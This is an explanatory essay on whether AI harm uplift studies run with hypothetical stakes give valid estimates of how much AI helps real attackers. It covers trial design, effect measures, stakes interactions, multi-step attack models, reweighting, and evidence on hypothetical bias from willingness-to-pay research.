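# Ecological validity of AI harm uplift studies run with hypothetical stakes

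## What AI uplift studies measure and where real stakes are missing

An AI uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Researchers have run such studies on programming, legal work, customer service and medicine. In harm uplift studies, the task stands in for something like defrauding a stranger, shifting people's political views or preparing a biological attack. Researchers use these studies to estimate how much more damage a person with bad intentions could do with the system than without it.

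Experimenters cannot hire terrorists, put victims' savings at risk or let an attack go ahead. Nearly all harm uplift studies therefore run with hypothetical stakes, meaning that participants gain or lose little or nothing of what they would in the real situation. AI developers and regulators act on the results, so it matters whether those results hold for real attackers and real victims.

### The comparison and its two scales

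Uplift studies take their design, the randomized controlled trial, from medicine. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to an AI arm, which does a task with the AI system, or a control arm, which does the same task with a stated alternative, usually ordinary internet search. They measure the same outcome in both arms, such as whether a laboratory procedure worked or how many points experts gave a written plan. Uplift is the change in outcome caused by AI access. Because it can be zero or negative, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the word a misnomer in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*.

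Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a chatbot for a difficult task may be more persistent or more technically minded than people who don't, and might have done better anyway. Wilson, Westgate and Aronson (2025), in *The Art of Experimentation in the Laboratory and Online*, describe a serious mistake of this kind in medicine. Nurses who took estrogen during menopause had fewer heart attacks than nurses who did not, and based on this and similar findings, doctors prescribed hormones to thousands of women. When researchers later assigned women to treatment at random, they found that estrogen raised the risk of heart disease. Better-off women had been more likely to seek the treatment, and they also had better medical care.

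Suppose a study has 100 volunteers in each arm, and 10 succeed in the control arm and 20 in the AI arm. Absolute uplift is the difference between the two success rates, which here is 20% minus 10%, or 10 percentage points. Relative uplift is the risk ratio, the success rate in the AI arm divided by the rate in the control arm, which here is 20% over 10%, or 2. The two measures can rank the same results differently.

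| Successes per 100, control arm | Successes per 100, AI arm | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10 points | 2 |
| 50 | 60 | 10 points | 1.2 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 points | 5 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 points | undefined |

The estimated number of extra successful attacks is the difference multiplied by the number of people who would try. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues prefer the ratio in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), and Anthropic has used it in its own studies. They give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a safety evaluator. The third case in the table meets that threshold, even though AI access adds fewer successes there than in the first two.

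The ratio has two further weaknesses. First, it is undefined when nobody in the control arm succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues treat such a result as infinite uplift and as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. That is sensible when unaided success really is impossible, but a small trial cannot establish that. If the true success rate were 3%, about one in twenty control arms of 100 people would still have no successes. Second, Vaccaro and colleagues argue that ratios are comparable across very different measures, including subjective quality scores, but this is true only if the scale has a meaningful zero. Raising a plan's score from 2 to 4 gives a ratio of 2, but if the scale started ten points higher, the same improvement would be from 12 to 14, a ratio of about 1.2.

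Either number also depends on which tools the control group could use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines increasingly have AI built in, so an "internet only" group may get AI help unintentionally. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend also testing the AI system alone. If it does as well by itself as the people using it, those people may be doing little more than passing along its answers.

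Organizations define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organization RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access as uplift, while Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) reserves the term for help to bad actors. OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next, which involve no human participants.

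### Who runs the studies and who acts on them

Universities, independent research institutes, governments and AI companies all run uplift studies. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of this work and discussed 16 studies with them. The median study had 110 participants, the smallest fewer than 20 and the largest nearly 5,000. Seven studies dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse by an attacker, and the interviewees did not expect three of the 16 ever to be published. The interviewers found people largely through referrals, and only one person from an AI company responded, so the sample is incomplete and probably underrepresents companies' internal studies.

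Those internal studies matter because developers use evaluations to decide how to release their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the evaluation group METR, reports that a developer typically names a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and tests its models against it. When a model gets close, the developer tightens security around the model and adds safeguards to the product. Some thresholds are worded so that testing them more or less requires an uplift study. Vaccaro and colleagues quote OpenAI as promising to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with biological threats, and Anthropic as promising to identify models that "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction. "Counterfactual" implies a control arm and "significantly" implies an effect of a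 certain size, but neither phrase specifies how large the effect must be.

Laws are a second source of demand for evaluations. The European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and Paskov and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. The EU has also issued a voluntary code for complying with the Act, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research center. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers four specified risks from general-purpose AI (GPAI): weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The chapter lists human uplift studies among suitable evaluation methods, and signatories agree to release a model only if they find its risks acceptable. A study that finds little uplift can therefore help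 justify a release, even if the finding is wrong because the volunteers had no reason to try hard.

### Four kinds of validity

Psychologists have long sorted the ways in which an experiment can mislead, and uplift researchers have borrowed their vocabulary.

Internal validity is the confidence that AI access alone caused the difference between the arms. Random assignment provides most of that confidence, but control participants who secretly use a chatbot at home reduce it.

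Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. Much harm research relies on a proxy task, a safe or measurable substitute for the harmful act that researchers cannot test. In a planning exercise, for example, participants write an attack plan or protocol that experts grade and nobody carries out. The grade measures the ability to do harm only if people who write better plans would also be better at carrying them out.

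External validity is the degree to which a causal effect found in one study holds for other people, settings, times and outcomes. Wilson and colleagues give the example of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants followed instructions to deliver what they believed were electric shocks. Critics suspected that the prestige of Yale University, where Milgram worked, explained the obedience. He repeated the experiment in a shabby office in Bridgeport, Connecticut, and obedience fell only slightly. He had to move the experiment to learn that the setting contributed to the result but was not essential to it.

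The EU code calls for both internal and external validity in signatories' evaluations. Its glossary defines external validity in terms of "model behaviour outside the evaluation environment", which fits a test of a model alone better than an uplift study, where much of the doubt is about how people behave. But the code also suggests that developers document how the test differs from the real-world context, and a frank account would have to include the lack of real stakes.

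A workable modern definition of ecological validity is the degree to which a study's setting, task and motives resemble the real situation closely enough for its result to hold there. The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who coined the term in the 1940s, originally meant a correlation between a cue that a person can perceive and a fact that the person wants to infer. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*, a 2020 commentary, gives the example of guessing a stranger's age. If gray hair correlates closely with age, it is a cue with high ecological validity. Brunswik used a different term, representative design, for the demand that researchers sample situations as carefully as they sample people. Later writers conflated the two ideas, and some now use "ecological validity" as a synonym for external validity, which is broader.

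In *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) argue that the term "ecological validity" does more harm than good, because researchers seldom define it and often use it to dismiss experiments they dislike. They trace the habit to a dispute at the end of the 19th century between Edward Thorndike, who studied how hungry cats learned to escape from puzzle boxes, and Wesley Mills, who objected that a cat shut in a small box could not be expected to behave naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the set-up unnatural without identifying a concrete fault in it. Holleman and colleagues want researchers to specify the context they care about instead of referring to the "real world".

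Their advice is sound, and following it does not require giving up the term. A critic who says only that "the volunteers weren't real criminals" is repeating Mills's complaint. To turn it into an objection, the critic has to say which feature of a real criminal's situation was absent and why its presence would change the measured uplift.

A study that resembles real life can still mislead. In 1968 the psychologists Elliot Aronson and J. Merrill Carlsmith distinguished mundane realism, the extent to which events in a study are like events in ordinary life, from experimental realism, the extent to which participants take the situation seriously and feel its effects. Wilson and colleagues illustrate the difference with Cyberball, a computer game of catch in which two other players, actually controlled by the program, stop throwing the ball to the participant. Hardly anyone meets this situation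 in daily life, yet people find it intensely unpleasant. An uplift study can easily have mundane realism without experimental realism. Researchers might copy a company's email system down to the logo and still have participants who treat the study as a mildly interesting puzzle.

Prize money can raise engagement, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that good incentives may change performance dramatically. They may also tempt participants to break the study's rules for a bonus. Engagement alone also doesn't ensure psychological realism, a third notion that Aronson and his later coauthors added to describe whether the mental processes in an experiment are the same as those outside it. A student may work very hard to win a prize, but without the state of mind of someone trying not to get caught.

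### Three places where stakes go missing

Stakes can be absent for the person who would do the harm, for the person who would suffer it, and in the event itself.

A real attacker risks prison or injury for money, revenge or a political end. Motive and danger plausibly affect how long someone persists after a failure, how carefully they check an AI system's answers, and whether they dare to put the question to a service that may keep records. Weapons studies lack both, because researchers give students, professionals or domain experts a harmless task that calls for some of the same skills, and a volunteer who gives up loses only an afternoon or perhaps a bonus. Paskov and colleagues point out that the motivations and constraints of such stand-ins differ systematically from those of real adversaries, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concedes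 that a truly representative group of participants is probably impossible to recruit.

Persuasion studies measure how people respond when their answers have no consequences for them. In a common design, paid volunteers read a message or talk with a chatbot, then rate how much they agree with a claim. A person deciding how to vote or whether to give money to a cause has to live with the decision, and so has more reason to check the claim or ask a friend. This gap arises only when the harm depends on the target's choice, so it does not affect trials of laboratory skills, where there is no target to persuade.

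Researchers also take care to prevent real harm. A typical fraud experiment sends people a simulated scam message, counts how many click on a link, and ends before any money leaves anyone's account. The click rate measures only one early stage of the crime. An actual fraudster still has to keep the victim's trust through further steps, get a payment past the bank and hold on to the proceeds, and AI might help more or less with those steps than with the first message. Planning exercises stop even earlier, before anyone has acted.

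A study can have some of these gaps without the others. In a wet-lab trial, participants do physical laboratory work and researchers measure the results, so the work can fail, but no one involved wants a weapon. When a company tests its staff with a fake scam message without telling them when it will arrive, the stakes are real as far as the employees can tell, because their accounts seem to be in danger, but the sender risks nothing and no money changes hands.

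## How missing stakes can distort a comparison between people with and without AI

A study without real stakes can still measure uplift correctly, because neither arm has them and the estimate depends only on how the arms compare. If volunteers work less hard than real attackers would, both success rates may be too low while the gap between them is right. The estimate is wrong when real stakes would change performance more in one arm than in the other.

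### The stakes interaction

Let Y(a,s) be the success rate of a group of people, where a is 1 if they have access to the AI system and 0 if they don't, and s is 1 if they face real stakes and 0 if they don't. A typical harm uplift study observes only two of the four possible success rates, Y(0,0) and Y(1,0), which are the two without real stakes.

| | No real stakes | Real stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Control arm | Y(0,0) | Y(0,1) |
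| AI arm | Y(1,0) | Y(1,1) |

Measured uplift is Y(1,0) − Y(0,0), while the uplift that matters for safety is Y(1,1) − Y(0,1). Subtracting the measured figure from the real one gives the stakes interaction:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) − Y(1,0) + Y(0,0)

This expression gives the entire error that missing stakes introduce. If it is positive, the study has understated uplift, and if it is negative, the study has overstated it. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* explains that medical researchers use the same expression when they test two treatments in one trial, to find out whether the combined effect is larger or smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

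Suppose that 10% of the control arm and 20% of the AI arm succeed without stakes. If real stakes would add the same amount to each rate, such as 20 points, the rates would be 30% and 40%. The difference would still be 10 points, but the ratio would fall from 2 to about 1.3. If real stakes would instead multiply each rate by the same factor, such as 2, the rates would be 20% and 40%. The ratio would still be 2, but the difference would grow to 20 points.

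Proportional effects do occur in medicine. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) describes data on drugs for high blood pressure, which multiplied the risk of a stroke by 0.6 in patients at mild and moderate risk alike. The absolute reduction was 0.6 percentage points for the mild group and 8 points for the moderate group. Someone who knew only the mild group's result could have predicted the moderate group's risk ratio but not its absolute reduction.

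Missing stakes can distort either the difference or the ratio between the success rates of people with and without AI. When two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one of these scales, according to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*. So if both AI access and real stakes change success rates, a study without stakes will get the difference, the ratio, or both wrong. A claim that stakes "don't matter" for uplift is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio.

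### When AI replaces effort and when it rewards it

Missing stakes can make uplift look too large or too small, depending largely on how effort affects the results of someone using the AI system. Two invented cases show the range.

In the first case, AI replaces effort by quickly supplying something a determined person could find alone after a week of searching. Volunteers in the control arm give up before then, so the AI arm does much better. Real stakes would keep the control arm searching and close part of the gap.

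In the second case, AI helps people more when they put in more effort. The system's first answers are vague or partly wrong, and only people who check them, ask better questions and try again get much out of it. Volunteers ask a few questions and stop, so AI access barely helps them, even though it would help a determined attacker a great deal.

| Invented case | Control arm | AI arm | Difference | Risk ratio |
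|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces effort, no stakes | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3 |
| AI replaces effort, real stakes | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| AI rewards effort, no stakes | 10% | 12% | 2 points | 1.2 |
| AI rewards effort, real stakes | 15% | 35% | 20 points | 2.3 |

The stakes interaction is −10 points where AI replaces effort and +18 points where it rewards effort. If the two cases were two products, a study without stakes would rank them in the wrong order. The product that replaces effort would appear to give ten times as much uplift as the other, even though it gives half as much in real use.

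A few experiments have varied both AI access and money, which allows a small-scale estimate of how stakes change uplift. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), 450 people recruited online worked on short reasoning problems that have a tempting wrong answer. An AI assistant gave the right answer to about half of the problems and the tempting wrong one to the rest. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. Without the payments and feedback, participants solved 42.4% of problems alone and 49.6% with the assistant available, an uplift of about 7 percentage points. With them, participants solved 64.2% alone and 63.3% with the assistant available, so there was no uplift.

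Part of that result comes from the assistant's deliberate errors, which make it a poor model of a capable system. On the problems where the assistant was right, uplift fell from 26 points to 17 with incentives. Participants with incentives followed correct advice slightly more often, but uplift fell because incentives improved unaided accuracy by 22 points and accuracy with correct advice by only 13. One would expect this if AI replaces effort. But Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, so their experiment can't separate their effects, and the unaided figure comes from a single problem per person.

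Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied AI advice that was nearly always wrong. They asked participants questions about small visual details in films, which their chosen model could not answer reliably. In three experiments, they paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. In the first, payment improved accuracy by a similar amount with and without AI, so AI access lowered accuracy by about as much with payment (16 points) as without it (18 points). In the later two, they reminded participants of the payment at every question. Payment then improved accuracy only among people with AI, so the loss of accuracy from AI access shrank from 17 points to 11 in one experiment and from 20 to 13 in the other.

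In both sets of experiments, low stakes mostly exaggerated the effect of AI, whether the advice was helpful or harmful. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of people checking factual claims, also found that AI assistance helped less when the checkers could earn a bonus for accuracy. These results give some reason to suspect that unpaid studies of quick questions overstate uplift from a good system. They are much weaker evidence about a project that takes months. When the assistant just gives an answer, a persistent user can get little more from it than a lazy one, so tasks like these are unlikely to reveal cases where AI helps people more if they try harder.

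More effort doesn't always bring more success. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) offered students in Nairobi very large payments for avoiding well-known reasoning errors. The students spent 40% longer on the problems but did only slightly better, or no better at all. On a task like that, even a large difference in motivation between volunteers and attackers might leave measured uplift almost unchanged.

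Stakes can also change uplift without changing how anyone uses the AI system, because success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose AI access always multiplies a person's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by four. A 1% chance of success would rise to 3.9%, a gain of about 3 percentage points. A 50% chance would rise by 30 points to 80%, while a 95% chance would rise by only about 4 points. If a task is so hard that unmotivated volunteers almost always fail, real stakes could move success rates into the middle range, where the same help adds far more percentage points. If the task is fairly easy, real stakes could push both groups' success rates toward 100% and shrink the difference.

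### From one step to a whole attack

A real attack requires many steps to succeed, whereas the discussion so far has treated success as a single event. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk by multiplying the number of people who attempt an attack, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that all the necessary steps succeed, and the damage from a successful attack. Uplift studies usually test one or two of these steps.

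If an attack has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 3.1% of the time (0.5⁵). If AI raises the chance of success at one step to 90%, a study of that step will find a 40-point gain, but the attack's overall chance of success rises only to 5.6%. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is 1.8 for both the step and the whole attack, because the other four steps multiply both rates by the same amount.

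If the steps are not independent, neither number applies. The table shows four situations in which a study of one step would report the same gain, from 50% to 90%.

| Situation for the other four steps | Whole attack without AI | Whole attack with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance at each, independent | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| 90% chance at each, independent | 32.8% | 59.0% |
| Half the people have a 90% chance at every step, half have 10% | 29.5% | 29.5% |
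| One of the steps is impossible for this person | 0% | 0% |

In the third situation, the same people tend to succeed at every step. The skilled half already had a 90% chance at the step where AI helps, so they gain nothing. The unskilled half improve a lot at that step but still fail at the others. A study that recruited both kinds of people and tested only that step would show a large average gain, all of it among people who still couldn't carry out the attack.

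Now suppose AI helps only with the impossible step, raising its chance of success from 0% to 50% while the other steps stay at 50%. The chance of a successful attack then rises from zero to 3.1%. A study that left out this step, perhaps because it was too dangerous to test, would find no uplift. This is why risk modelers look for bottlenecks. Murray and colleagues cite an analysis of AI-assisted cyberattacks that defined a bottleneck as any step needing at least a tenth of the attack's total resources, and measured how much AI reduced the resources those steps needed.

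Real stakes also affect how often people retry. Suppose that volunteers try each of the five steps once, while a determined attacker makes up to three independent tries at each. Three tries at 50% give an 87.5% chance of at least one success, and three tries at 90% give 99.9%. The attacker's overall chance is then 51.3% without AI and 58.6% with AI help on one step. AI help adds 7.3 percentage points to the attacker's chance, compared with 2.5 for the volunteers, but it multiplies the attacker's chance by only 1.1, compared with 1.8 for the volunteers. The study would therefore understate AI's effect on the attacker in percentage points and overstate it as a ratio. A laboratory also doesn't reproduce the consequences of a failed attempt, which may use up scarce materials or alert the police.

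### Capability and the number of attempts

Uplift trials recruit people to attempt a task, so they can't show how many would have tried it without being asked. AI might persuade some people that they could carry out an attack they had thought was beyond them. The risk that the AI company keeps records might deter others.

The number of attempts can matter more than the success rate. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try a certain fraud and 2% of them succeed, making 20 successful frauds. A new AI system doesn't improve their chances, but it draws in 4,000 less skilled people, 1% of whom succeed. There are now 60 successful frauds a year. A randomized trial with the original 1,000 people would correctly show zero uplift, and the average success rate across all 5,000 people would be only 1.2%, even though successful frauds had tripled.

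*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes efficacy uplift (a higher chance that an attack succeeds), volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (the ability to attack more valuable or better defended victims). Its models of nine kinds of cyberattack rely on estimates from experts and from language models standing in for experts. No single factor accounted for most of the added risk across the nine.

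The estimates for the number of attempts are also less certain. When nine cybersecurity experts gave figures for one of the attacks, they disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. Part of this disagreement comes from the scales, since a probability can't exceed 100% but a count of attackers can be any size. Still, it means that a very precise trial may remove only a small part of the uncertainty about risk. For example, Murray and colleagues describe work that starts from a hypothetical 10-percentage-point increase in the share of science undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and estimates how much more likely a lone terrorist would be to cause an epidemic. That calculation depends on how many people with those skills would want to cause one, which an uplift trial can't measure.

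### Carrying a result over to real attackers

Some differences between volunteers and attackers are fairly easy to correct. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of a given age in both cities, the solution is to take the effect for each age group in Los Angeles and average those effects using New York's mix of ages. For uplift, the formula is:

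U(target) = Σ U(z) × T(z)

Here U(z) is the uplift that the study measured in group z, T(z) is the share of real attackers who belong to that group, and Σ adds the products for all groups. Suppose that 80% of the volunteers are beginners, who gain 2 points from AI, and 20% have relevant training and gain 15 points. Average uplift in the study is 4.6 points, but if 60% of real attackers have that training, the corrected average is 9.8 points. To correct a risk ratio, researchers need to reweight each arm's success rate and then divide, because a population's ratio is generally not the plain average of its groups' ratios.

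The formula relies on the assumption that volunteers and attackers in the same group gain equally from AI. This is easier to defend for some groupings than for others. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the correction can fail if researchers lack data on age and group people by language skills instead. Age determines the response to treatment, and people with the same skill level might be young in one city and old in the other. A biology trial that grouped people by years of college coursework could make the same mistake if laboratory practice determined how much they gained from AI.

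Reweighting also requires what statisticians call overlap, meaning that every kind of person in the target population must have some chance of being in the study. *Overlap Violations in External Validity* (Huang, 2024) illustrates the problem with a trial of cash grants for young adults in northern Uganda. The grants increased vocational training by an average of 337 hours. Reweighting the sample to resemble the rest of the region by age, education and similar characteristics reduced the estimate to 207 hours. But everyone in the trial had filled out a grant application and passed a screening, so the sample included nobody who lacked the initiative to apply. Better data on motivation wouldn't have helped, because the sample had no unmotivated people to weight more heavily.

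The resulting error equals the share of the target population missing from the study, multiplied by the difference between AI's effect on the missing people and its effect on everyone else. If 30% are missing and AI helps them by 10 points more, the estimate is 3 points too low. In a harm uplift study whose target is real attackers, the missing share is usually 100%. Reweighting can make the volunteers match attackers in age or education, but it can't show how much AI helps people who face prison, because the study includes none.

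Recruiting motivated volunteers doesn't replace the missing stakes. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, most participants in laboratory trials are likely to be college students who are already highly motivated and familiar with AI. These students may well work harder than some attackers would, but none of them has to avoid getting caught.

If every uplift study has hypothetical stakes, adding participants can't show how stakes affect the results. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, try to predict the effect of small loans in Bosnia from trials in six other countries. Interest rates, loan sizes and other conditions differ between the countries, and the analysis has nine terms for such differences. Six countries allow only five independent comparisons, so the data can't determine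 all nine effects. Adding borrowers within each country makes that country's result more precise but provides no new comparison between countries. Likewise, adding participants to these uplift studies provides no comparison between levels of stakes.

Researchers can state an assumption and calculate the range of answers it allows, as in this example adapted from Boyarsky and colleagues. Suppose that one study offers no prize, gives volunteers a day to work and finds 5 points of uplift. Another offers a large prize, gives them a month and finds 17 points. Nobody can tell from these results how much of the extra 12 points comes from the prize and how much from the time. If the two effects add together, and neither can change uplift by more than 10 points, the prize accounts for between 2 and 10 of the 12 points. Uplift for people with the prize and only a day would then be between 7 and 15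 points. Neither study includes fear of arrest, so any range for its effect comes entirely from the analyst's assumptions.

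## Experiments that compare hypothetical with real choices

Economists have long needed to know what people would pay for things that nobody sells, such as a clean coastline. Usually they have to ask, and people can name a generous sum because they know they won't have to pay it. Economists have run experiments on this problem since at least 1972, although Crane (2018), in *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*, traces the concern to the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, when lawyers had to put a figure on cleaning up and protecting the Alaskan coast. The experiments are probably the largest body of evidence on how hypothetical stakes change what people say and do.

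### How large the gap is

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say or do when a choice is imaginary and what they do when it has consequences. To measure it, researchers ask about the same good in the same way, with and without actual payment. When the payment is real, the rules must give people a reason to state their true value. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) describes a common method. Each person states the most they would pay, and the researchers then draw a price at random. Anyone who stated at least that much has to buy at the drawn price, and everyone else goes without. A person who misstates their value therefore risks either paying more than the good is worth to them or missing a price they would have accepted. The researchers then divide the average hypothetical value by the average real one. A ratio of 1 means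 no bias, and a ratio of 1.5 means that hypothetical values were 50% higher on average.

Several meta-analyses have collected ratios of hypothetical to real values. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2003) found 83 of them in 28 studies. The median was 1.35, and half of the ratios lay between 0.85 and 1.50. The mean was higher, at 2.60, because a few ratios were very large. The top ten averaged 10.3, with a maximum of about 25, while the other 73 averaged 1.54. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern in 462 ratios from 87 studies. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) covered 131 studies, and Crane reports that people said they would spend almost twice what they actually spent. Schmidt and Bijmolt looked only at consumer goods and services and found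 an average overstatement of only 21%.

| Meta-analysis | Studies | Average ratio | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 | 2.60 | 1.35 |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 | 2.11 | 1.41 |
| Penn and Hu | 131 | almost 2 | not reported |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 | 1.21 | not reported |

Much of the disagreement comes from how each analysis treats extreme results. Schmidt and Bijmolt dropped two outliers, in which people had overstated by factors of about eight and nine. They also averaged the logarithms of the ratios, which reduces the influence of very large values. For example, ratios of 0.5 and 2 have an ordinary average of 1.25, but averaging their logarithms and converting the result back to a ratio gives 1.

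Atozou and colleagues' average also depends on the mix of studies. It combines 171 ratios from studies that tried to correct the bias, with a mean of 1.42, and 291 from studies that did not, with a mean of 2.52. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that the ratio was about 18% higher for specialty goods, which people put a lot of effort into choosing, than for everyday purchases. The median is a better guide than the mean to what a typical study would find, and the long tail shows that any particular study can be far off.

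Some comparisons find no gap. *Meta-Analysis of the Probability of Disparity between Actual and Hypothetical Valuation Responses*, by Little, Broadbent and Berrens, covers 225 comparisons from 96 studies. About 60% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Some of the other 40% may have been too small to detect one. But in 16 of Schmidt and Bijmolt's 115 ratios, people paid more than they had said they would.

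Nobody has a good theory of when the gap will be large, and attempts to find patterns in the data have produced contradictory results. This includes results for students, who make up many of the volunteers in uplift trials. Murphy and colleagues found more bias among students, but all their student studies took place in laboratories, so the setting might have been responsible. Schmidt and Bijmolt found less bias among students, and Penn and Hu found that students were no less reliable than other people. On this evidence, recruiting older volunteers would not reliably reduce the gap.

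A single unusual study can also create an apparent pattern. In 2001 a meta-analysis by John List and Craig Gallet found more hypothetical bias when researchers asked how much money people would accept to give something up than when they asked how much people would pay for it. Murphy and colleagues rechecked the data and found that this difference depended on two ratios of hypothetical to real values, both above 25, from one study that had used different question formats for the two values. *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept* (2021) later examined 86 records from 21 studies, most of which showed little or no bias, and also concluded that one study had shaped the perception of extreme bias. Harm uplift research has far fewer studies, so one unusual trial could easily dominate its overall results.

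The real choices in these experiments are an imperfect measure too. Wuyang Hu told Crane that he takes real spending in them "with a grain of salt", because participants may know that someone is watching them and that the shop isn't real. He suspects that the true gap between hypothetical and real choices could be larger than the measured one.

### Three remedies

Economists have developed several ways to reduce hypothetical bias without making people pay. The most popular is cheap talk. In a short script that people read before answering, researchers warn that respondents usually overstate what they would pay, and ask people to answer as if the money were real. The name comes from game theory, where it means non-binding communication.

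According to Crane, cheap talk closed 41% of the gap in Penn and Hu's 2018 analysis. *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2019) pooled 67 studies and found that cheap talk lowered stated values by about 20%. These figures are compatible. For example, if people say they would pay $20 for something they would really buy for $10, closing 41% of the gap lowers the stated value to $15.90, which is about 20% less.

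Individual studies are much less consistent. *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, a 2025 review by Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, found 12 studies that had tested cheap talk and published the script. Three found it effective, four had mixed results and five found that it did not work. The scripts ranged from 36 to 392 words, and length had no clear relation to success. Cheap talk may have failed in some studies because there was little bias to correct. In one of the five, people choosing mandarin oranges showed no hypothetical bias in the first place, and Penn and Hu found that cheap talk works better where the actual bias is larger.

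The successes are also hard to interpret. As Xhakollari and colleagues describe them, all three compared hypothetical answers with and without the script, and none compared those answers with real purchases. People might have stated lower values because the script made them more honest, or because they inferred from it that the researchers expected lower values.

In a certainty follow-up, researchers ask people whether they would buy something at a given price, then ask how sure they are, and count unsure "yes" answers as "no". Crane reports that this closed 99% of the gap between hypothetical and real choices. Atozou and colleagues also found that it had a larger effect than cheap talk. Their estimates imply that it cuts the ratio of hypothetical to real values by almost half, compared with a quarter for cheap talk.

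It is hard to decide how certain respondents must be for their hypothetical answers to count. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say they would buy something and 30 really would. Counting only those who rate their certainty at 7 out of 10 or higher might leave 40 buyers, while a cutoff of 8 might leave 30 and a cutoff of 9 might leave 18. To know that 8 is the right cutoff, a researcher would already need the real figure, which is what the survey is meant to estimate. Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, found strong evidence that the method can remove the bias completely or overcorrect it, and called for more studies that include binding payments.

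The third remedy relies on consequentiality, a participant's belief that an answer may affect a real outcome. A survey about a new park is hypothetical because nobody pays on the spot, but respondents who think the city council will read the results have a reason to take it seriously. Crane reports that stressing the importance of honest answers closed 95% of the gap. But the evidence for this remedy is thinner, since only 17 of the ratios that Atozou and colleagues collected came from studies with an explicit question about consequentiality.

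Little and colleagues explain that people may have a reason to answer dishonestly even when they believe their answer matters. In a binding vote on whether everyone should pay a tax for a park, people do best to vote for what they want. But if a company asks whether people would buy a new product, anyone who might want it has a reason to say yes, because that makes the company more likely to sell it without committing them to buy it. In line with this theory, they found that studies of votes on public goods were about 31 percentage points less likely to report a significant gap between hypothetical and real choices than studies of yes-or-no purchases of private goods.

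Of these remedies, consequentiality is the most useful for uplift research, because it can apply to behavior as well as to stated intentions. For example, an unannounced test with a fake scam message applies it to behavior. Cheap talk and certainty follow-up could help when a persuasion study asks people what they would do after reading a message. They can do little for a laboratory or hacking trial, because a volunteer who gave up after an hour has not given an overstated answer that needs correcting. Asking how long they would have continued with a terrorist's motivation would only add another hypothetical question.

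### From overstated values to uplift

The ratios above measure how far answers in one condition depart from real behavior. If everyone overstated by the same factor, a study could still get the ratio between its two arms right.

Murphy and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that people overstate by the same proportion at every amount. In their model, the ratio of hypothetical to real values rises with the amount stated. It is about 1 for a stated value of $10, 1.5 for $21.50 and 2 for $32.50. Suppose people said they would pay $21.50 for a product after reading an ordinary advertisement and $32.50 after reading one written by an AI system. The stated increase would be 51%, but the model's real values would be $14.33 and $16.25, an increase of 13%. A more persuasive message would then increase exaggeration as well as actual demand, and the study would overstate uplift both in dollars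 and as a percentage.

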